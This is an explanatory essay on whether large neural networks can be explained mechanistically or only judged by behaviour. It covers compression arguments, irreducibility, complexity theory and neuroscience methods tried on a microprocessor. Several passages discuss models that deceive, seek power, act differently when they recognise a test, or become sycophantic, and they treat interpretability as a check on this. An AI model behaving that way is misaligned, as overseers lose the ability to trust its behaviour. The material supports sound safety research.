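# Can large neural networks be explained from the inside, and what can their behaviour alone tell us?

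## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and so are many systems that recognise objects in photographs. Engineers can copy such a program, run it and read every number in it, but they often cannot say why it gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability research tries to explain why. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a trained network by finding the internal parts and steps that cause its outputs. Researchers disagree about whether this can succeed with the largest networks, and about how much a failure would matter, since people predict and trust one another without knowing in detail how each other's brains work.

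### Where the numbers come from

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function. A common unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where w₁, w₂ and b are weights and the result, a, is the unit's *activation*. With inputs 2 and 1, weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −3, and b = 0, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. Change w₂ to 1 and the same inputs give an activation of 2. The activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. Weights stay fixed once training has ended, whereas the network computes fresh activations for every input.

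A *language model* is a network that takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Large ones have billions or even trillions of weights, and nobody knows in advance which values would work. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the way around this. Developers start with random weights and have the model predict the next word of a snippet of text. A separate algorithm then nudges the weights in the direction that makes the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. In its simplest form the nudge to a weight w is

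w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, with L = −log p(correct word)

where L measures the error, the derivative gives the rate at which the error grows as w grows, and η is a small step size. The rule contains nothing about grammar, geography or arithmetic. A model becomes good at those things only because weights that support them make the next word easier to predict. Companies then train the model further, so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

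Researchers often score a language model by its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). For example, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three words multiply to 1/64 and give a perplexity of 4, the same score as a model that divides its probability equally among four words each time. A perfect predictor would score 1, the lowest possible perplexity.

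Someone with *white-box access* to a model can read its weights and record its activations, while a customer typing questions into a chatbot has *black-box access*, to inputs and outputs only. The outputs include any reasoning the model writes before it answers, so Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes Claude, treats reading that reasoning as a black-box method in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

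Quanta Magazine likens white-box access to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but finds that the numbers don't explain the model's behaviour and are little help in predicting its response to a new prompt. Running the model on that prompt reveals the response without explaining it. A typical model with a hundred billion weights does something like a hundred billion multiplications to produce a single word. Each is trivial to check, but a complete list of them would give no reason for the answer. Anthropic faced the same problem when it began its search for concepts inside Claude, since looking inside the model reveals "a long list of numbers".

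### Four things that "understanding" can mean

People who say that nobody understands neural networks, and people who reply that of course their makers do, are often talking about different things.

Developers choose the network's design, the data and the training algorithm, and they could repeat the process. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared this to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can plant the seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

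Researchers who look for the mechanism inside a network usually describe it in terms of *features* and *circuits*. Features are patterns in the activations that represent something, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Circuits are sets of connected parts that carry out one task together. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Inside the model, a feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which combines with a feature for "capital" to activate one for Austin.

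Prediction means saying beforehand what the system will do with a new input. Control means changing the system on purpose and getting the expected change. For example, Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Any of these can exist without the others. Training is a crude form of control, and developers had it long before they could describe any mechanism inside the models. A cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by one fixed rule, has a completely known mechanism, yet for some rules the only known way to find the pattern after a million steps is to compute all million steps. Successful control can also mislead the experimenter about the mechanism. Quanta Magazine reports that even when researchers have strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, they can sometimes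 alter the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao as saying in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". He probably meant the mechanism, since the people who train the models know the recipe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a similar distinction in an interview for Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard*. He said people can understand these systems "in important ways", but may not be able to fully understand how they produce their outputs.

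### The argument in steps

The case for doing without a full explanation has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A large neural network is too complex for any explanation of its mechanism that a person could grasp.
2. People are just as opaque to one another, and yet they predict and trust one another.
3. Whatever makes this possible between people is also available between people and networks.
4. Therefore people should judge networks by their behaviour or, where behaviour is not enough, build them differently, for instance so that they look facts up and do not store them all in their weights.

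Altman makes the comparison with people most plainly. At a conference in Geneva in May 2024, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him whether a company that does not understand its models has a reason to stop releasing more powerful ones. According to the transcript, dig.watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman answered that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but people can still tell that Thompson is able to follow rules and can ask him for the reasons behind an opinion. Altman added that the models' behaviour was extremely well characterised.

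The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor reaches much the same conclusion without appealing to the brain. In VentureBeat's *The Interpretable AI Playbook*, Kapoor warns against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its internals. Most technologies have to perform reliably under real conditions, but nobody demands that they be fully transparent. Some effective safeguards, such as filters on a model's responses, do not require examining the model's internals.

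The third premise is usually left unstated, but the argument fails without it. A person predicting a neighbour can reason from their own, roughly similar mind, but has no such advantage with a network. In the same interview, Altman called it a mistake to assume that AI systems are human-like in their thinking, capabilities or limitations, and said he preferred to regard them as "an alien intelligence". If he is right, people's success in predicting each other is weak evidence about networks, and the conclusion has to rest almost entirely on behavioural tests of the networks themselves.

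### Terabytes and paragraphs

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are too complex to explain (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). Researchers want a description of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to work with, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see these demands as conflicting. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes and a paragraph fills less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If one existed, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far simpler. This is a claim about compression that can be stated exactly in mathematics. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said similarly that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian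 in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

A paragraph is a very strict limit, though. People use cell biology and tax codes by looking up the part they need, without holding the whole in short-term memory. A thousand-page account of a network, with a good index, would be a few thousand times longer than a paragraph and might still be useful. This reply doesn't address Hendrycks and Hiscott's second point, that any summary drops rare cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and risks often arise in those cases. But a finite set of behavioural tests leaves out rare cases too, so the point doesn't favour judging networks by behaviour.

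Hendrycks and Hiscott compare large neural networks to other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole has properties that a few parts would not show. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain what a person does by adding up the contributions of neurons. People cannot fully explain even themselves. A driver, for example, often cannot say why they took one parking space and not the one beside it. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe this tacit knowledge with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase "We know more than we can tell". They see little reason to expect a clear step-by-step account from a model of comparable complexity, and they call the belief that understandable steps exist inside it an assumption.

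The weather example is of limited help because traditional computer forecasts ignore molecules but still depend on knowing the mechanism at a coarser level. They calculate pressure, heat and moisture from physical laws, one block of air at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott use the comparison with people to show that explanation is hard. Altman uses it to argue that going without an explanation is tolerable, which does not follow from explanation being hard.

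Hendrycks and Hiscott also support their theoretical argument with past results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. Researchers studying Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months to find a group of parts involved in one task, and a slight change in the task's format weakened the result. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from a decade of such work as "roughly nonexistent".

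Hendrycks and Hiscott favour *representation engineering* over looking at behaviour alone. The method looks for patterns of activity spread across many neurons, then strengthens or weakens them. They justify working at this scale by pointing out that models often behave much the same even after researchers remove entire layers. They credit the method with making models more honest and more resistant to attack. Hendrycks helped to develop it, which may colour the essay's comparison with rival methods. It also needs white-box access. Of the four kinds of understanding, they give up on a fine-grained mechanism but keep control and a coarse account of what the activations represent.

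### The hope of a brain scan

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had published the opposing case a month earlier. It begins with the possibility that training might produce a model that tends to deceive, in which case its outward behaviour would be unreliable evidence. Amodei compares testing for deception by talking to the model with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody would trust it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he added that some situations are impossible to stage in advance. His example is a watch, which can tick normally a month before it breaks, although someone who opens the case may find the weak part.

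Amodei acknowledged in the 2025 essay that researchers had found little of the mechanism. Most single neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated words and concepts, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Anthropic separated some of these concepts with sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. It found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found 3 per cent or less. Researchers had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, out of what Amodei expected to be millions.

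The hope is hard to dismiss because it does not depend on finding the rest. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI" that would have a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Doctors use brain scans to find tumours without a complete theory of the brain, and a scan of a network could be similarly useful even if no person could ever grasp a full explanation of the network. In one trial of the idea, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei also wants developers to be very wary of training a model on the results of the scan, because training a model to look healthy would make the scan worthless as an independent check. He bets that a reliable version will exist within five to ten years, and says Anthropic's goal is to detect most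 model problems by 2027.

Researchers disagree about whether a partial view is enough for safety. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires knowing how a trained system works as a whole, and that explaining it piece by piece does not provide this knowledge. They therefore recommend mechanistic interpretability, using discovery strategies from the life sciences. In their view, the complexity of large networks remains a serious obstacle that a good scanner would not overcome.

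*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems. Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic in December 2026, from trying to fully understand models to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This shift was not an endorsement of studying behaviour alone. Lindsey expects that reading models' written reasoning may catch less, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

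The larger ambition still has defenders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, and that they can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of weights. Two researchers were sceptical, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

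### What would count against each premise

The claim that networks are too complex to explain can be challenged in several ways. Researchers can use mathematics to determine whether a system that takes terabytes to store must also take terabytes to explain. They can also replace parts of a network with their explanations of those parts and measure how much of its performance survives. If little survives, the tools may be at fault. Neuroscientists can check for this by trying their methods on a system whose workings they already know, such as a computer chip.

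Studies that forecast what people will do from their past behaviour and their answers to questions test the claim that people predict one another well without looking at brains. If the forecasts are poor, human trust must have a basis other than prediction, and a network may lack that basis. The unstated premise that networks resemble people in the relevant way can be tested in two ways. The first is to work out, using logic and statistics, how much any finite set of trials can establish about a system that might behave differently when it shows signs of recognising a test. The second is to measure how often forecasts of an AI model's behaviour come true.

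The conclusion is that we can either judge large networks by their behaviour or build them differently. Experiments can help test the first option by giving some investigators only black-box access to a flawed model and letting others also see inside it. If those who can see inside regularly find flaws that the others miss, behaviour is not enough. The second option depends on whether a model that looks facts up can match an ordinary one, and on whether its remaining weights are any easier to explain.

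## Mathematical arguments about how short an explanation can be

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes an earlier and more careful argument related to Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison of terabytes with paragraphs. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can understand this code after a course. Training then produces millions of weights, and neither of them knew anyone who felt they understood how those weights let the network distinguish a cat from a dog. They attribute the difference to compressibility, which is how much someone can shorten a thing without losing what it does.

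### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has such a list for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the useful rules of Go have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. They also estimate that there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each.

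A large number of possible games does not by itself rule out a short explanation of how to play well. Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, can have as many positions as you like, but a player in a winning position can win by writing the heap sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of ones in each column. Even Go has a short perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and then choose the move with the best guaranteed result. That program fits on a page, but no computer could ever finish running it. Nobody has a short program for perfect Go that also runs in a reasonable time.

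Networks can also have short descriptions that aren't useful explanations. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. In principle, its training code, the rules of Go and the random numbers it started from are enough to regenerate all its weights. Together they form a very short description of the network, but they don't explain any of its moves.

The argument from balloons is stronger. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. These facts can't be derived from a general law. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and guess that they may know megabytes about each. A system with the same knowledge has to learn it from the world and store it.

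### A short program and a long table

*Description length*, the number of bits needed to write down an explanation or a program, makes this exact. Split the description of a system into two parts:

L(system) = L(program) + L(table, given the program)

The program contains the general principles, and the table contains whatever the principles do not predict. For a model that knows the birthdays of a million people, the program ("find the name, return the date") takes a few lines. If all 365 dates are equally likely, each birthday needs log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, so the table needs about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. Fewer bits could not work for every possible set of birthdays, because there would be fewer possible explanations than sets. Two different sets would then have to share one explanation, which could not be right about both.

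Lillicrap and Kording divide both networks and brains in this way. In a network, the short part consists of the architecture, the measure of error and the learning rule, and the long part comes from the training data. In a brain, the short part is the anatomy and the rules by which connections change. The genome limits the short part to 6 billion bits, much of which is redundant or unrelated to brains. They therefore advise neuroscientists to focus more on how the brain learns than on how it works once it has learned.

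For networks, research on the short part, the program, has advanced since 2019. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of training is emerging from simplified cases that mathematicians can solve completely and from simple empirical laws, such as those that relate a model's performance to its scale. They aim for a theory of coarse statistics, and remark that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world. If they succeed, the program will be well understood, but the reason a particular model gave a particular answer would still lie mostly in the table. They leave that kind of question to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology and their own theory to physics.

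The size of a real model's weights gives only an upper limit on the length of its table. Lillicrap and Kording themselves cite a network that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with a fiftieth of the weights. They report that researchers could not readily get networks trained on the same images below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still far too many to read as an explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore overstate the gap by some unknown factor when they compare terabytes of weights with a paragraph.

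Lower limits are harder to prove. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is a length beyond which nobody can use them to prove that a particular string has no shorter description. His result does not affect the birthday argument, which concerns sets of birthdays in general rather than one particular set. The claim that a given model's weights are close to incompressible is therefore a conjecture, and may well remain one. It is much safer to say that a model that knows a great many unrelated facts has no short complete description.

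Some neuroscientists hope for a level of description between a program and a table. Physicists can predict a gas's behaviour from its temperature and pressure without tracking its atoms, so perhaps a few quantities could describe a brain too. Lillicrap and Kording answer that atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may bear traces of events since birth. They add that a compact account could not do what the brain does in complicated domains, because it would lack the necessary facts. That seems right, but requiring an explanation to do what the brain does is a very high standard. An account of how a library's catalogue works can be correct and useful without containing the library's books.

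### Systems with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility* concerns the time a prediction takes more than the length of an explanation. In *A New Kind of Science*, he calls a system irreducible if nobody can predict its behaviour without going through almost as many steps as the system itself. An idealised planet is reducible, because we can use a formula to find its position in a thousand years without working through the days in between. Wolfram contrasts this with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change colour by a fixed rule. In rule 30, a cell turns black if either its left neighbour is black, or the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, but not if both conditions hold. The rule fits in one sentence, yet it is difficult to work out the colour of a cell far down the pattern without computing the rows above it.

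Several writers have applied the idea to AI. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean W. Ball describes neural networks as emergent orders, which, like markets, result from human action but not human design. Ball thinks such orders are almost always inscrutable, and warns that laws demanding perfect explainability will age badly. Ball also quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who worried that most features may be too rare for anyone to detect, a kind of "dark matter". In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The builder can explain the wall's pattern only by saying that those stones happened to be there. Wolfram adds that guardrails meant to make language models predictable typically seem to make them much less powerful.

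*The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on an AI safety forum, applies the argument to safety research. It argues that a future AI agent and its surroundings will plausibly form an irreducible system, in which case the most efficient way to predict the agent is to run it in exactly those surroundings. The author recommends simple safety plans based on coarse models, such as limiting what the agent can do. A commenter replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than people. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Many safety questions are similarly coarse, such as whether a model contains a computation that checks if it is still in a test environment. The author largely accepted the point about detailed predictions but remained somewhat pessimistic about coarse ones.

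Computer scientists proved part of this in the 1960s, when they showed that some problems take a large number of steps whatever program one writes for them. The wider claim is that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple tends to be irreducible. This follows from Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a generalisation from examples, not a theorem. Wolfram writes only that one of the book's own illustrations "appears" irreducible, and nobody has proved that a trained language model is. Small networks that match the accuracy of much larger ones are some evidence against the strict version of the claim, though two networks can be equally accurate without always giving the same answer.

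Even if a model were irreducible, people could still predict its next answer by running a copy of it, which takes seconds. Prediction gets difficult when the model acts for weeks among people and other programs, because nobody can run copies of those people and programs.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to all these arguments. Potts argues that networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists seem undaunted. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because Rule 30 is also closed, deterministic and man-made. Complete access to a system removes the problem of measurement, which is a big problem in biology, but it doesn't make explanations shorter or predictions faster. The appeal to biologists is better. They have no short, complete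 account of a cell, but they can explain how it copies its DNA without explaining everything else it does.

Potts does not claim that current interpretability methods are good enough. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible for the sycophancy. If their livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

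### One entry at a time

Reading a model with a trillion weights at one weight per second, without stopping, would take about 31,700 years (10¹² weights ÷ 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year), so reading all of them is impractical. If the model is incompressible, it has no short complete explanation, but it could still be possible to explain each behaviour on demand. People use an encyclopedia in this way, looking up one entry at a time, although the whole cannot be compressed into a paragraph.

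Such an explanation might be quite short. Suppose that a model contains a billion concepts, as Amodei thought even a small one might, and that 100 of them are active while it produces one answer. Picking out one concept among a billion takes log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 30 bits, so a list of the active ones takes about 3,000 bits, or under 400 bytes, which is well within the length of Hendrycks and Hiscott's paragraph. A real explanation would also have to include how the concepts affect one another, and the reader would need a dictionary of what each one means. The dictionary is the same long table as before, but nobody has to read all of it at once.

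The comparison assumes that a network's contents can be separated into entries, like the pages of an encyclopedia, but a network may spread each fact over many weights that also help store other facts. Mathematical arguments do not establish how far the facts can be separated in practice, so researchers rebuild a real model from their explanation of it and measure how much of its performance remains.

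Showing that a model never does something is harder than showing that it sometimes does. A single article is enough to show that an encyclopedia contains a libel, but showing that it contains none requires checking every article. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, which is far too many for anyone to check its answers one by one.

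Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Its results confirm that checking a claim about a network for all cases can be much harder than checking it for one. Suppose a network refuses a loan on the basis of yes/no inputs, and someone claims that three of those inputs guaranteed the refusal, whatever the others had been. If the network is a single unit, this is easy to check. The sign of each weight shows which value of that input favours approval, so one can set all the other inputs to their most favourable values and see whether the network still refuses. With several layers, which value of an input favours approval can depend on the other inputs, so this method no longer works. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that the check is then coNP-complete. This means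 that no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think this is false, but nobody has proved it.

A stronger requirement is that the same three inputs settle the decision for every possible applicant. According to *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024), this is hard to check even for the simplest network, a single unit. The difficulty comes entirely from having to cover every applicant.

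Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied the same kind of analysis to the inside of a network. They treat a circuit as a subset of the neurons, and ask whether some circuit below a given size can produce the network's output without the other neurons. A network of only 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, subsets. For one input the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed circuit is easy to check but, unless P = NP, no efficient method always finds one. The problem for all inputs at once is in a class that theorists believe is harder still. Networks with few layers are no easier in general. Adolfi and colleagues also considered five kinds of approximate answer, such as a circuit a little larger than the smallest, and proved that none makes the problem tractable.

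A less demanding kind of circuit is easy to find. A researcher can switch off a network's neurons one after another until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. The neurons still on form a circuit that gives the original output, and at least one of them is essential. With 300 neurons, this takes at most 300 runs. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. It may contain many unnecessary neurons, and it may not work on other inputs. They argue that popular automated tools, which also remove one component at a time, are well suited to finding such circuits. That would explain why published circuits often contain superfluous parts or fail on data that the researchers had not used.

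These theorems are about the worst case, so they cover networks designed to be hard to explain. Trained networks may have structure that makes explanations easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. Their results also show that the one-input problem can be translated into a standard logic problem, for which existing programs often work well in practice. Hardness results concern how much work it may take to find a small circuit, and do not show that networks lack short explanations.

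### Shorter proofs as a sign of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a model's mechanism makes claims about all its inputs easier to prove. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on the toy problem of picking the largest number from a short list. They then wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving that a model's accuracy is at least a certain level, and compared the computation each proof required with the accuracy it guaranteed.

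Two extremes frame the comparison. One can run the model on every possible list, which gives the exact accuracy and involves no understanding. Or one can prove, without looking at the model at all, that its accuracy lies between 0 and 100 per cent. In between, a proof has to group the inputs and find a worst case for each group. Good groups come from knowing the mechanism. These models work by directing most of their attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions, to the largest number. How much it gets depends mainly on three things: the largest number, the runner-up and the number in the last position. So a proof can treat all lists that agree on those three as one case. In a companion post with the same title, Gross and colleagues give averages over the 151 models:

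| How the proof works | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every list | about 1.1 trillion | 99.9% |
| Groups lists by the three numbers | about 34 million | 98.5% |
| Examines each path through the model separately | about 2 million | 83.2% |
| Also simplifies the attention calculation | about 2 million | 40.7% |

The second row is the best evidence that understanding the mechanism helps. This knowledge cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about 33,000 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than two percentage points. After that row, the guarantees fall steeply. The attention calculation depends on a table of numbers that is almost entirely one simple pattern. Its main component has a strength of just over 7,440, and the next one is below 15. The rest looks like noise, but a proof must rule out the possibility that the noise adds up in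 the worst way, and doing so with little computation lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 30 to 40 per cent.

Gross and colleagues expect this "structureless noise" to be the main obstacle for larger models, and I see no reason in their results to doubt it.

A separation of seven thousand to fifteen is unusually clean, but it still wasn't enough for a proof that needs little computation. Two suggested remedies are to replace worst-case guarantees with average-case ones, and to train a model further until it matches its explanation and the noise disappears.

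### If machines do the reading

Lillicrap and Kording mention the possibility that people will never understand a network trained on complex tasks but that "super-human entities", built with future AI, might. Such entities could use much longer explanations, because the limit on length came from human memory and patience. A computer that reads a billion weights a second gets through a trillion in 17 minutes. The hardness results would still hold, because they apply to any computer.

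A mathematical explanation of a network could be useful even if no person can understand it. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it wants explanations in mathematical form instead of natural language, and wants to use them to verify that a network will not behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw. The compact-proofs team had a similar purpose. Its slides, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), raise the question of whether researchers could build a trustworthy automated pipeline for explanations if human-level AI arrived tomorrow. Formal proofs suit this purpose because a short program can check a very long proof, so people need not trust the machine that wrote it or follow its reasoning. They would have a guarantee about the network without understanding how it works. So even if no person can grasp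 how a large network works, it does not follow that people can judge it only by its behaviour.

Others still hope that people will be able to understand the explanations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) tie understanding to compression, but point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. They also worry about alien concepts, which a model relies on but nobody can translate into human terms. The weak form of their "principle of explanatory optimism" is that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such a system. They present this as a conjecture, offer no argument for it, and say that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true.

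Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn these ideas into a definition of a good explanation. For an explanation E of a model's behaviour B,

L(B) = L(E) + L(B, given E)

The first term on the right is the complexity of the explanation, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes. The approach is to fix how many mistakes are tolerable and then look for the simplest explanation within that limit. The explanation must also be accurate about each part of the model it covers, since otherwise it could match the outputs but be wrong about how the model produces them.

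Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a model that names animals and their colours. If the two tasks look mixed together inside the model, an explanation may have to list every combination, which for ten animals and six colours makes 60 entries. Redrawing the model as two separate parts, without changing what it does, reduces this to 16. But the parts of a shorter description can be less familiar, so they also count the information needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has. If redrawing the model saves 1,000 bits of description but adds 1,200 bits of this kind, the explanation is worse. This amount depends on the reader, so the best explanation for a machine may be a bad one for a person, and nobody yet has a good way to measure it for people.

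## Tests of neuroscience methods on systems whose workings are known

Altman was right that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron. Nobody fully understands the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* either, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Nervous systems may be too complicated to explain, or neuroscientists' methods might miss even a simple explanation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes how interpretability researchers face many of the same problems as neuroscientists and have borrowed some of their methods, so the same doubt applies to neural networks. One way to check the methods is to try them on a machine that engineers already understand.

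### Looking for Donkey Kong in a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced every connection. A simulation based on their work runs the original games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treating the chip as an animal and the games as its behaviours.

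Engineers have a clear account of what the chip does. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, which adds them in binary, column by column. For each column, a small circuit takes the two digits, a and b, and the carry from the previous column, c, and computes

sum digit = 1 if one or three of a, b and c are 1, and otherwise 0

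new carry = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, and otherwise 0

A few logic gates, each made of a few transistors, can do this. Most computer science undergraduates learn this account, which hardly mentions individual transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to it.

One classic method is to damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors were each essential to exactly one game. These belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that one game happened to need while starting up, but a researcher who found similar cells in a brain might call them "Donkey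 Kong neurons".

Neuroscientists also plot *tuning curves*, which show how strongly a neuron responds to different values of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at some brightness levels than at others, but none of the five published examples has a direct role in setting the brightness. These preferences probably came from differences between stages of the game. The BERT neuron whose apparent preference vanished on a second dataset may have been misleading in a similar way.

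Correlations were no more helpful. Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, but the group did not behave like a set of independent parts. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in real neurons and often hope it will reveal how the neurons interact. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in different regions of the chip, they saw rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. They also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. The test found some true influences, but in one game it missed an obvious one.

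Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. The method looks for two smaller tables of non-negative numbers, W and H, whose product is close to the full table of activity, X:

X ≈ WH

H contains the six patterns, and W records how strongly each transistor follows each one. Some patterns matched the chip's clock signal, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but someone who knew only about them would not know that the chip fetches and decodes instructions, or that it contains an adder.

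These methods describe single transistors, pairs or averages, while engineers explain the chip through the operations that groups of transistors perform in sequence. The games also made the chip harder to analyse because they used many operations at once. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had repeated a single calculation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that such chips contain them.

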